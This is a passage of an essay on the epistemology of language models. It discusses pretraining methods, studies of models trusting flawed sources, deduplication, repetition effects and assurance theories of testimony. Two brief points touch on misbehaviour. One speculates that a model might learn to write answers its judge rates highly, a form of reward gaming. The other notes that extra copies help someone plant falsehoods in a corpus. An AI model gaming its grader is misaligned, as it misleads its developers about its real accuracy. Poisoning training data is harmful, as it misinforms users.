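Here p̄ is the copy's probability. Suppose the document names Sydney as Australia's capital, and the copy gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.3. If the model reasons that the capital is Canberra and its probability for "Sydney" falls to 0.1, the reward is ln(0.1/0.3), or about −1.10. If it reasons that this looks like a tourist's blog and tourists often make this mistake, so the next word is probably "Sydney", the probability might rise to 0.6, for a reward of about 0.69.

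The rewarded reasoning in this example does contain a good assessment of the source. Predicting people's errors sometimes requires recognising them as errors, so RLP could teach a model something about which writers to distrust. But it would give the same reward to reasoning in which the model concluded that Sydney really is the capital, provided the probability rose by as much. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the expected reward equals the amount by which the reasoning reduces the ordinary prediction loss, so the method still rewards a better fit to the corpus.

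Both methods improve performance on benchmarks. RLP raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary further training on the same tokens raised it to only 30.9. Dong and colleagues trained on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. In such a corpus, reasoning that predicts the text usually also gets the mathematics right. The gains are therefore weak evidence of what these methods would do with a web page whose author is wrong.

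### A stronger model as judge

Tan and colleagues, at Meta, come closer to building a check on truth into pretraining. They divide each document into chunks of 128 tokens. The model being trained writes its own versions of the next chunk instead of learning from it one token at a time. A stronger, post-trained model scores these versions, and training favours the best over the worst. In some experiments, the stronger model also rewrites the original chunk so the model in training can learn from an improved text.

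Tan and colleagues used the rewriting for safety. For factuality, they used only the judge, which compared 16 versions of each chunk. The judge gave a version 1 point if it contained no false statements, half a point if it contained something doubtful and 0 if it was clearly false, and added a score for general quality. They applied the method to a model with 1.4 billion parameters that had already had ordinary pretraining. Its average on a set of factuality tests rose from 42.3 to 57.6, a relative gain of 36.2%. Ordinary further training raised the average to 44.0, and the gain over that fairer baseline is about 31%.

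Tan and colleagues used the same model as judge in training and as grader in most of the tests, which could inflate the result if the trained model had learned to write answers that this particular judge rates highly. But scores also rose on two multiple-choice tests of common misconceptions that did not need a grader, from 22.4 to 27.7 on one and from 35.9 to 42.5 on the other, so at least part of the improvement seems real.

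This is the only method used during training that rewards a model for saying what is true, as opposed to what the corpus says, but it does not scrutinise the corpus. Tan and colleagues instruct the judge to assume that the human-written continuation is accurate and to treat it as the main reference, although the judge may also use its general knowledge. If the document names Sydney as the capital and the model in training writes "Canberra", the instructions could support either verdict, because "Canberra" contradicts the reference but agrees with the judge's general knowledge. If the document is wrong about something obscure, the judge has nothing else to rely on and will mark a true alternative as false.

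A developer could instruct the judge to assess the document as well. The judge's knowledge would still come mostly from pretraining on similar text, without scrutiny. Secondhand knowledge alone doesn't make a judge useless, since parents also learned most of what they know from other people. The judge can catch a blogger's mistake that most other writers avoid. But parents have also learned from experience, such as visiting places and mending things, that some of what they were told was wrong. A judge whose knowledge comes only from its corpus will tend to share any error that was common there, and will reward the next model for repeating it.

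### Checking after training

A model that didn't examine claims while learning them could still examine them later. Post-trained models can reason at length about a text in their prompt, compare it with other texts, and identify problems in it, but this doesn't establish how often they do so without being asked.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company had kept. In the key condition, an analyst disagreed with the other three and supported a different number with a plausible description of the method and an impossible statistic. In the customer example, the analyst reported a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from a sample of 2,400, but the interval should be more than fifty times wider for a sample of that size.

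When the models saw the analyst's claim alone and had to review its statistics, they identified this flaw in 95% to 100% of cases. They did less well in the other two scenarios. Five of the six models caught an implausibly high correlation in a public health example at least 75% of the time, and the sixth did so 20% of the time. None caught an impossible significance level in a marketing example more than 23% of the time. The models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so they were criticising partly because they had been asked for a review.

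Pradhan and Goley measured an analyst's influence by how far a model's estimate moved from the average of the other sources (0) towards the analyst's figure (1). In the thread, adding impossible statistics to the description of the method raised this influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did, across the models. A pull towards precise numbers doesn't fully explain this effect, because the models also favoured the analyst when asked only which source was most credible. They chose the analyst with impossible statistics in 76% to 100% of cases, but an analyst who gave no method or statistics in only 7% to 36%. Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible interval in 29% of its written reasoning, but still endorsed the analyst in about half of those cases.

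Pradhan and Goley also tried instructions. A general request to think critically did not help, so they gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical checks to make. They conclude that the checklist made the models more sceptical across the board rather than more discerning, because models that trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. Their figures allow a somewhat more favourable interpretation.

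| Model | Analyst's influence without checklist (impossible / valid statistics) | With checklist (impossible / valid statistics) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.28 / 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.38 / 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.36 / 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.70 / 0.81 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.26 / 0.54 |

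The checklist widened the gap between valid and impossible statistics in all six models (from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus). So the models could use the ability to some extent while weighing several sources, but only after someone who already knew what was wrong told them where to look. Two of them still trusted the impossible statistics more than before.

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, found a similar gap with sources instead of statistics. They invented agencies, crimes and disasters, so that models could not rely on what they already knew, and wrote about them in the style of encyclopedias, newspapers, internet forums and fan fiction. All the models could say which sources were better when asked directly. In one task, the only relevant document was untrustworthy, such as a short story in which a character recalls an agency's budget. Models were told to ignore unreliable sources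 and to abstain when unsure. Every model got this wrong more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the figure in nearly every case. The models did much better when a reliable document gave a different figure, and those that reasoned before answering did best.

Copying an answer from a short story isn't quite the same as believing it, since the model may only be reporting the one figure available, though the instructions ruled out answering on that basis. Developers have released stronger models since both studies, and the better results for reasoning models suggest that newer models may do better on the SMeL Test. However, models that reasoned at length in the later study still treated impossible statistics as credible, which gives some reason for caution.

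Slocum and colleagues' finetuned models could likewise recognise the disclaimers they had ignored in training. Pradhan and Goley propose that their own result also stems from training. In published text, the language of careful method is a fairly good sign of a good source, and statistics rarely contradict the stated method, so a model has little opportunity to learn to look for such contradictions. They didn't test this explanation. If it is correct, a model's later checking can't be relied on to find the errors it learned in training, because it tends to miss some of the same things.

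### Does a later check reach back?

Suppose the sleeper who woke up believing that Canberra is Australia's capital, because of a recording played in the night, confirms it in an atlas. The atlas then justifies the belief, and would do so equally well if the recording had never existed. Similarly, a mathematician who dreams a theorem and then proves it knows the theorem because of the proof, and the dream only suggested what to prove.

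The sleeper might instead discover that the recording was of a reputable encyclopedia, read out accurately. This gives the sleeper a reason to trust the source of the belief, though no new information about Australia. The discovery seems to complete the original support, and a reductionist could say that the belief now has testimonial justification from the encyclopedia, which it lacked at dawn. So later scrutiny can sometimes supply what was missing when the belief was formed, if the believer scrutinizes the source and can connect the belief with it.

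A model can state that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but it usually can't trace the claim to its sources. It has no record of which pages it learned this from, and thousands probably contributed. If it has a search tool, it can check the claim on a government website and base its answer on that. The answer then rests on text in the prompt, which the model had some opportunity to assess, instead of on pretraining. In the next conversation, the model may give the same answer without searching, and that answer will rest only on pretraining.

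A model can also check a claim without a tool, by testing whether it fits with everything else the model has learned. People do this too, and a good fit is some evidence for a claim when the other facts come from writers who didn't copy one another. But the model is still comparing one part of its training text with the rest, so it could catch a false claim that conflicts with the other text, but not one supported by consistent changes throughout.

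People's beliefs from early childhood are a harder case. Most adults first accepted that the Earth goes round the Sun when they were too young to question it, and few have looked into it since. Their belief still seems better supported than a child's, partly because they would have noticed by now if teachers, newspapers and space agencies had disagreed. They did nothing that counts as a check, but they kept the belief while being able to give it up for good reasons. Fricker's exemption for young children is easier to accept because those children grow into adults who can revise what they took on trust.

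Post-trained models have some of the adult's abilities but can rarely apply them to their own parameters. A model may recognize a bad argument in one conversation and still keep the claim it supported, if the model learned that claim in pretraining. Developers can compensate for this by using a finished model to filter its successor's corpus or to judge the successor's continuations, as Tan and colleagues do. The first model's scrutiny then becomes part of the next model's training, and on Goldberg's view it could contribute to that model's justification as a parent's vigilance contributes to a child's. But a judge that accepts a confidence interval fifty times too narrow would pass that weakness on to its successor.

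## Does it matter how often a text is seen?

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure the news in it is true. He uses the example to make a point about memory. A traveller unsure when a train leaves might picture the timetable, but if nothing can show that the picture is accurate, it can't confirm the remembered departure time. Justification, Wittgenstein says, "consists in appealing to something independent". A second copy of the paper isn't independent, because it would have carried the same headline whether or not the headline was true.

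A claim can recur in training because developers run the same document through more than once, because the corpus contains many copies of one report, or because several writers found out the same thing separately. Each recurrence produces another gradient update. Rereading a page helps a human reader remember it, but only a separately researched account gives the reader independent evidence for the claim.

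### Ten witnesses and ten copies

Suppose a minor painter died in either 1871 or 1874, and nothing favours either year at the start, so the odds are 1 to 1. A writer who is right about such things 80% of the time reports that it was 1874. The writer would say so with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Bayes' theorem gives:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the report if true ÷ probability of the report if false)

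One writer's report that the date is 1874 multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, which raises the probability from 50% to 80%. A report from a second, equally reliable writer who researched the date separately multiplies the odds by 4 again, provided that one writer's mistake does not make the other's more likely. Ten such reports together multiply the odds by 4 to the tenth power, or 1,048,576.

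A website that reprints the first report without checking it would print 1874 whether the date is right or wrong, so the reprint multiplies the odds by 1. Ten copies of one report therefore leave the odds at 4 to 1. A learner that multiplied by 4 for every copy would put the chance of error at about one in a million when it is one in five. If it learned a thousand dates this way, about 200 would be wrong, although its estimates would predict no errors.

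Many real reprints fall in between. An editor who prints every true report but rejects half of the false ones is twice as likely to print a report if it is true, so each reprint doubles the odds that the report is true. A similar question arises when experts disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, criticised the idea that a novice should settle such a dispute by counting the experts on each side. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's criticism relies on a "non-independence principle" that is not true in general. The editor example shows at least that someone can depend on another person's report and still add some evidence.

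Zach Barnett proposes asking whether we should have expected experts to agree. If we could have predicted with certainty that two experts, or twenty, would reach the same conclusion, their shared belief is only as much evidence as one expert's belief. By this test, a site that prints whatever a news agency sends adds no evidence to the agency's report, but an editor who often rejects stories adds some by printing one.

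Most people who have written that Canberra is Australia's capital learned it by reading, so few of the thousands of pages with this claim come from strictly independent witnesses. But readers would soon have corrected a writer who named Sydney. Agreement among pages that many people could have corrected is much better evidence than a single page.

*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the number of records a reader is given from the number of separate origins behind them. The number of origins depends on the claim, because two articles may share one measurement and still have independent evidence about something else. A reader cannot always tell the number of origins from the wording, since two sentences might read the same whether they came from one origin or two.

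### What training does with the copies

In next-token training, the model's probability tends towards the share of documents that continue in each way, as in the earlier case of Canberra and Sydney, rather than being reached by multiplying odds. Suppose nine pages copied from one writer say the painter died in 1871, and three pages by writers who each researched it separately say 1874. If each writer is right 80% of the time, the evidence favours 1874 by 4³ ÷ 4, or 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. A model that matched the frequencies would give 1874 a probability of 3 in 12, or 25%.

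Matching frequencies misstates the strength of the evidence even when no writer copies another. If ten independent writers said 1874 and one said 1871, the evidence would favour 1874 by 262,144 to 1, but the model would give it a probability of only 91%. The model would still favour the better-supported answer, as it does whenever the writers are equally reliable and work independently, but copying can make it favour the wrong one.

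Real models don't match frequencies exactly, and some described earlier partly discounted random errors or unreliable sources. But copying repeats the same error consistently, and Krestnikov's models mostly failed to filter out consistent errors. The loss also doesn't directly reward working out how many origins a claim has, since a copied page is one more text to predict.

### What deduplication removes

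Developers try to remove repeated text before training, a step called deduplication. They do this mainly because duplicates waste computing power and can make the model worse, as *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains. Removing copies also brings the number of documents closer to the number of original sources, though that isn't the developers' aim.

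In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) measured how well a standard method finds near-copies of news articles. They broke the opening of each article into overlapping runs of five words and linked two articles from different outlets if they shared an estimated 60% of their combined runs. In a sample of 200,000 English articles, this linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share must be higher, because many articles' copies were not in the sample. Of the 150 linked pairs they examined, 52 were news agency stories, 40 came from papers with the same owner, 22 were other syndicated pieces and 8 reproduced the same press release. One was an article republished by another outlet, and the other 27 were linked by mistake because of shared text such as login pages.

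The method works well on lightly edited reprints. When Metales and colleagues removed an article's agency credit, first line and last 30%, as a client newspaper might, the method still linked 92% of the edited versions to their originals. When they had language models reword the same articles while keeping every fact, it linked none of them. If the nine pages about the painter were copied from one another, deduplication would probably remove most of the extra copies, but if each site had reworded the text, all nine would stay in the corpus.

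Finding the reworded copies is difficult because independent accounts of an event also resemble each other. A reporter who covers the event separately usually adds a new witness, figure or quotation, so Metales and colleagues flagged a later article as a copy if fewer than 40% of its names, numbers and quotations were new. This test caught 81% to 91% of the machine rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. It caught only 11 of 63 pairs in which outlets had published their own versions of material from the same source. Journalists who write up a press release tend to add their own details, which makes their articles look more independent than they are.

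A few missed copies do little harm if the aim is only to reduce a story's weight. With 92% detection, about one of ten copies of a false story remains on average. Missed copies do more harm to a learner that accepts any claim with two apparently separate sources. The chance that at least one of ten copies escapes detection is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%, and with thirty copies it is about 92%. Sending more copies therefore helps someone plant a falsehood in such a learner.

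*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) points out that even aggressively deduplicated corpora retain near-duplicates, paraphrased templates and web pages with redundant content. Developers could merge all documents about the same event, but this would discard independent confirmations along with the copies.

### Learning by repetition

People can often remember a fact after reading it once, but language models usually need more than one exposure. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of why. They resumed pretraining on partly trained versions of OLMo, a model whose training data is public, with invented passages mixed into the usual text. One passage described the government of Mars under a leader called Zorgon. Some passages appeared once, some ten times in the same words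 at intervals of 100 training steps, and some ten times in different words.

Each time the model trained on a passage, the probability it gave to the facts in it rose immediately, then fell as training moved on to other text. Each time the number of training steps since the last exposure doubled, the model lost about the same fraction of the initial gain. If the next exposure came soon enough, the new gain added to what remained. Chang and colleagues infer that there is a "learnability threshold", an interval between exposures beyond which a model forgets everything it gained before it sees the fact again. On this hypothesis, a model would never learn a sufficiently rare fact, however long it trained.

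Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases, but the gains from copies faded faster, and the two were about equal after 2,000 steps. The immediate gain did not grow as pretraining progressed, though it was larger in a model with 7 billion parameters than in one with 1 billion. So a model late in training has learned more facts but is not much better at learning a new one from a single page.

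Later work supports the importance of frequency. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo on 1,197 facts in twelve languages and counted the documents in its corpus that mentioned both halves of each fact, such as France and Paris. Across groups of facts, the correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93, but the count predicts individual facts less well. In English, the best cut-off was 108 documents. Predicting a correct answer above it and a wrong answer below it was right 82% of the time, but OLMo answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have done almost as well. *LMEnt* (2025) likewise found that models recall frequent facts better, but that frequency alone does not determine which facts they learn and forget.

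When researchers control how often a model sees a fact, they find that it needs many exposures to learn it. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes models with 360 million parameters that were trained on invented facts. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures or so and levelled off at around 1,000. These models are very small, and larger ones should need fewer exposures.

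Varied wording also helps. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained on one repeated statement of a fact often gave answers that were only approximately right. They were also worse than models trained on varied examples at applying the fact or combining it with others. Ten paraphrases of one press release may teach a model its content better than ten exact copies would, even though the paraphrases are still testimony from a single source.

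The effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that repeated mathematical text could largely replace new mathematical text. Repeating Wikipedia text twice did only modest harm, but heavier repetition made the model much worse at predicting Wikipedia pages it had not seen. One possible reason is that a mathematical method applies to new problems, while the date of one painter's death doesn't help a model predict another's.

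### Facts that appear once

Many facts, such as a birthday given in a single obituary, appear only once in a corpus. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that these facts are connected with the rate at which a pretrained model states falsehoods, even if all its training data was true. They consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which can't be worked out from patterns in the data. They assume that each question has one correct answer, which is chosen at random, independently of the others, and can be written in only one way. They also assume that test questions come from the same distribution as those in the corpus, and the corpus may include "I don't know" as an answer.

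The singleton rate is the number of questions that the corpus answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, W is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how much probability the model and the corpus give to the answers that the model rates above a certain threshold. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and no miscalibration, the error rate must be at least about 18%.

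The proof is about facts that the corpus never states, and it does not show that models get once-stated facts wrong. Kalai and colleagues note that a learner could answer every question that the corpus had answered, even once, by memorising the answers. The singleton rate matters because it can be used to estimate how many facts the corpus leaves out, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings and 20 of them are the only sighting of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, a corpus with many once-stated birthdays probably omits many others. A model has no information about a birthday it has never encountered, so any date it gives has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

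A model could avoid these errors by always saying that it doesn't know, but it would then predict the corpus badly, because the text usually gives a date. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, and a well-calibrated model has to give dates about as often as people do in similar text. Post-training can change this, so the theorem doesn't show that finished chatbots must make such errors. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that a suitable algorithm with enough good data can make the rate of false statements as low as we like. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, because enough data would leave few facts unseen.

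In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found the predicted pattern in simulations with a very simple language model. As the share of facts stated only once rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, around 6% of the corpus, halved the false statements in some cases. The extra weight provided no new evidence, but it made the model more truthful by making it less well calibrated.

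In real pretraining, a model is also likely to fail on many facts that the corpus does state once, because it tends to forget them, as Chang and colleagues describe. This seems to be a problem for a reliabilist who wants to credit models with justified beliefs. Someone who reads in an obituary that a neighbour was born on 12 March can know it from that single reading. If they forget, they will usually realise that they no longer know. But when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large post-trained model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts, all wrong.

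A reliabilist's verdict depends on which process is being assessed. Answering birthday questions from pretraining is unreliable because many of the answers are false, so on that description even a correct answer about Einstein comes from an unreliable process. But the process could also be described more narrowly as answering questions about facts that hundreds of documents state, which is very reliable. The narrower description seems more appropriate because the model's state differs between common and rare facts. It can have a settled disposition to give the same date for Einstein's birthday however the question is worded. If it gives three different dates for someone else's birthday in three attempts, it has no false belief about that birthday, only a habit of producing dates. A fact that appears once will often leave the model without a belief, and then there is nothing for testimony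 to justify. The person who asked for the birthday still has a problem, because a guess can look the same as a well-supported answer.

### Repetition and belief in people

Repetition affects what people believe as well as what they remember. In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino held three sessions, two weeks apart, in which students rated how true plausible statements were. Some statements appeared in every session, and the students came to rate these as truer than new ones. *CogBias* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that put the average size of this "illusory truth effect" at half a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, a typical repeated statement gets a higher rating than about 69% of comparable new ones.

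The usual explanation is that people process a repeated statement more easily and mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Prior knowledge only partly protects them. Lisa Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made statements seem truer even when they contradicted something the participants knew, for example that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2018) found no effect for wholly implausible statements, such as that the Earth is a perfect square. Similarly, disclaimers helped the finetuned models discussed earlier resist only the most egregious claims.

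So people also treat copies as confirmation to some extent, though that doesn't make it reasonable. If a man buys ten copies of a newspaper and becomes surer of a headline with each one, his extra confidence has no support, even if everyone at the newsstand does the same. But people can also reason about where copies come from. Once somebody tells the man that all ten came off one press, he can see that he learned nothing from the other nine. Similarly, newsrooms that require two sources for a story treat two publications relying on the same source as one source.

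### Copies in a prompt

Models can sometimes do this kind of reasoning when the copies are in a prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* tested 13 models on conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, each presented in a table with a named source. The models generally preferred a government agency's version to a social media user's, but all 13 switched to the user's version when the user's table appeared twice. Repeating the content had a far larger effect than naming more users. Showing the same user's table twice shifted the average preference by about 30 percentage points, and showing two tables from different users shifted it by about 34, while naming both users above a single table shifted it by only about 6.

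Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but mostly not enough to restore their original preferences. Finetuning was more effective. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, it reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% in one small model. The models had to choose an answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning, so the results may overstate the problem for models that reason first.

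Metales and colleagues asked four models to judge 80 false claims about invented people after reading reports from invented news outlets. Without a report, the models accepted almost none of the claims. The table shows the percentage of claims each model accepted in other conditions.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports, three outlets | Three identical reports, one outlet | Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source | Three differently worded reports |
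|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6 | 71 | 0 | 74 | 34 |
| phi4 (14B) | 21 | 90 | 62 | 82 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 61 | 0 | 100 |

The smaller models, Llama and phi4, treated copies from different outlets as confirmation, and the note had almost no effect on them. Both accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three, so they weren't simply counting. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in some respects. Three copies did not convince it significantly more than one report did, and it gave more weight to reports in different words. But a reader should trust three reports that are really one about as much as a single report, whereas Pro accepted 64% of the claims after one report and none after the note. The note seems to have acted as a general warning, and Pro rejected true claims too.

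Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, repeated claims in a simulated social media feed and found a different pattern in each of four models. Only Gemma-3-4b showed a clear illusory truth effect. Qwen2.5-7B rated repeated claims higher on every scale, not just truth, and GPT-5-nano was slightly sceptical of them. So not every model mistakes copies of a claim for independent evidence when it reads them in context. A model has much less chance to avoid this mistake during pretraining, because a note saying that nine pages share one source would be one more text to predict.

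### Rereading and counting

Suppose one student needs to read a flashcard three hundred times to remember that Canberra is Australia's capital, while a classmate needs to read it only once. Once both remember it, we wouldn't say that the first student's belief has less support than the classmate's, or three hundred times as much. By the human-case test, a model's need for repeated exposure is therefore a superficial difference. The truth-tracking test gives the same result if developers run the whole corpus through training twice. The three pages that give 1874 for the painter's death become six and the nine that give 1871 become eighteen, so the shares don't change, and the model has more chances to learn facts that it would otherwise forget.

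Developers may instead repeat only some documents, such as an encyclopedia. This increases the encyclopedia's share of the training data, which amounts to trusting it more than other sources. That may well be sensible, but the gain in accuracy depends on whether the developers have judged the source correctly.

Copying a report changes the shares even if no one has judged its source. This does limited damage when nothing in the corpus disagrees with the report. The man with ten newspapers still has whatever support the first one gave him, and only his added confidence is unfounded. When sources conflict, as they do about the painter, copying can leave the model with the less well-supported answer. A reliabilist will object that this produces errors, and a reductionist will object that being copied is no reason to trust the original writer. Many anti-reductionists would treat the three independent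 reports of 1874 as a defeater for the copied report.

A person who finds the date 1871 on nine websites may well mistake them for nine independent sources, and we might excuse this if nothing suggested that the sites shared a source. But if all nine misspelled the painter's name in the same odd way, a careful reader would suspect copying and count them as one. Training may discount exact copies in a cruder way. Once a model has memorised a passage, it predicts the next copy almost perfectly, so that copy produces hardly any update. A reworded copy is less predictable, so it should keep changing the model for longer. Deduplication is also most likely to miss reworded copies.

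## Does it matter that nobody is speaking to the model?

A reader misled by a newspaper can demand a correction from the editor, since the journalist was writing for readers like them. A model trained on the same article can't do this, and it isn't clear that the journalist told it anything. Reliabilists may think this difference has no bearing on how well the model's beliefs are supported, but for defenders of the assurance view it is the main reason to deny that a model learns by testimony.

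### What a speaker offers a hearer

In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Richard Moran distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. He argues that by telling someone something, a speaker explicitly assumes responsibility for its truth, and so gives the listener a reason to believe it that is different in kind from ordinary evidence. Suppose a traveller in Sydney asks a railway clerk which city is Australia's capital, and the clerk says it is Canberra. If the traveller believes this only because railway clerks usually get such things right, the traveller is treating the clerk as an instrument and, on Moran's view, overlooking the responsibility the clerk took for the answer.

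As Schmitt explains in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, Moran thinks the clerk's assurance gives the traveller a reason, but whether that reason is a good one depends on whether the clerk is sincere and took proper care in forming the belief.

Hinchman (2005) argues in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* that if someone tells you it is noon and you don't regard this as any reason to believe it, you slight them, unless you doubt something other than them, such as a watch you saw them bang against a lamp-post. If you overhear them telling another person the time, you can ignore it without slighting anyone. Hinchman explains this difference by treating telling as an invitation to trust, which only the person addressed can turn down.

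On Hinchman's analysis, a speaker tells a hearer something only if the hearer recognises the speaker's intention to give them access to an entitlement to believe it. The speaker must also intend the hearer to gain that access by recognising this intention. The hearer acquires the entitlement by trusting the speaker, provided that the speaker is trustworthy on the subject and there is no contrary evidence that the hearer ought to have. In a later paper, *Can Trust Itself Ground a Reason to Believe the Trusted?* (2012), Hinchman adds that a trusting hearer relies on the speaker's attitude to being relied on, as well as their attitude to the claim.

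People sometimes want someone to believe something but deliberately avoid telling them. In one of Hinchman's examples, Stephen wants Anna to believe that she was cruel to her mother, but expects an argument if he tells her so. So he remarks, as if musing to himself, that some of what she said seemed a bit cruel. Anna may well come to believe it, but because Stephen appears not to have addressed her, she can't demand that he justify the claim as she could if he had told her.

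On Benjamin McMyler's view, a speaker who testifies assumes a responsibility to meet challenges to what they said, and a hearer challenged by a third person can refer the challenge back to the speaker. *Testimonial Epistemic Rights in Online Spaces* (Boyd, 2022) gives an example. If Ken tells you that the Blue Jays won and you repeat it to someone who doubts it, you can reply that Ken said so and leave the challenge to him. A review of McMyler's book *Testimony, Trust, and Authority* points to an awkward consequence for hearers who have been lied to. A liar only pretends to assume this responsibility, so the deceived hearer may have no right to refer the challenge back.

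A model in pretraining seems to have none of these advantages. Nobody addresses it, and a gradient update doesn't require it to recognise that anybody meant to tell it something. It doesn't trust the writer, at least in Hinchman's sense, which requires being ready to stop trusting on evidence that the writer is unreliable. It can't ask the writer what a sentence meant, and it has no grounds for complaint if the writer misled it. Many human readers lack some of these advantages too. Nobody can question a dead historian, for example, but people still learn from the historian's books.

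### The eavesdropper and the diary

Jennifer Lackey's best-known objection to the assurance view concerns an eavesdropper. Miranda Fricker (not the local reductionist Elizabeth Fricker) discusses it in *Group Testimony?*. Ben tells Kate that their boss is having an affair with an intern, and Earl secretly listens in. Kate and Earl know the same things about Ben and the boss, are equally good at judging what people say, and both believe Ben. Lackey asks what could make Kate's belief better supported than Earl's. Although Ben gave his assurance only to Kate, it is hard to think of anything.

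The truth-tracking test gives the same result. Both beliefs are true if Ben is right and false if he is lying. Kate might do better by asking Ben how he knows, but that advantage would come from the conversation that follows, not from the assurance itself.

A private diary is not even addressed to another person. Suppose a clerk who moved to Canberra with the parliament in 1927 wrote in a diary that the heating failed in the first week. A granddaughter who finds the diary can learn that the heating failed. Her belief seems well supported, since the clerk was there and had little reason to invent it. Hinchman allows that people may sometimes tell things only to themselves, and perhaps the clerk did. Either way, the clerk did not tell the granddaughter, so if the entry is wrong, she has no grounds to feel that her grandparent betrayed her trust.

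Defenders of the assurance view can reply that Earl and the granddaughter have evidence but no assurance. Miranda Fricker develops this reply with an example. If your neighbour promises you to feed your cat and lets it go hungry, the neighbour has betrayed you. If the neighbour had made the promise to your friend instead, you might be disappointed in someone you had thought dependable, but the person betrayed would be your friend. Similarly, Kate and Earl may both resent Ben for lying, but only Kate can say that he betrayed her. Miranda Fricker concludes that Kate has a different kind of reason to believe Ben, but accepts that this reason may not make her belief any better supported than Earl's.

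Lackey also puts the objection as a dilemma. An assurance from someone untrustworthy gives no good reason to believe anything. If the hearer already has sufficient reason to think the speaker competent and sincere, that reason seems to justify the belief without the assurance. Schmitt makes a similar point by comparing assurances with promises. If you promise to weed my garden, I have a good reason to rely on you even if you promised irresponsibly, because you are still bound by the promise. But if you irresponsibly assure me that it rained in Portland, your commitment doesn't make it likely that it rained. Schmitt accepts that an assurance can give a practical reason to trust someone, but denies that it gives the kind of reason that justifies belief.

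Miranda Fricker answers that an assurance does add such a reason when the listener already has grounds for trust. A dentist who tells a patient that a wisdom tooth is coming through commits to being right about it, which bears on how likely the claim is to be true. But this doesn't work when the patient has no grounds for trusting the dentist. Most patients would become more nervous if a dentist paused before drilling to insist on being qualified. Fricker accepts that the extra reason is superfluous if we only want to know whether the patient may believe the dentist.

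This makes the view more plausible but weakens it as an objection to models. If the commitment makes the claim more likely to be true, then anyone who knows about the commitment, including Earl, can take it into account. Unlike Earl, Kate can still leave Ben responsible for her belief and hold him to it. That matters a good deal between colleagues, but it isn't extra support for the claim about the boss. Faulkner, who defends the idea that trust gives reasons, also thinks that something further has to connect those reasons with the truth (*The Presumption of Assurance*, 2021). Faulkner assigns this role to presumptions that must themselves be true, and applies the same logic to beliefs based on evidence.

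The human-case test suggests that a belief can be well supported even if nobody addressed the believer. But Earl understands that Ben is making a sincere claim to Kate, and a model may lack this understanding. If Earl had thought they were rehearsing a play, he would have learned nothing about the boss. The granddaughter likewise knows that she is reading a diary and not a novel. Training on the same words can update a model even if it doesn't distinguish sincere claims from fiction.

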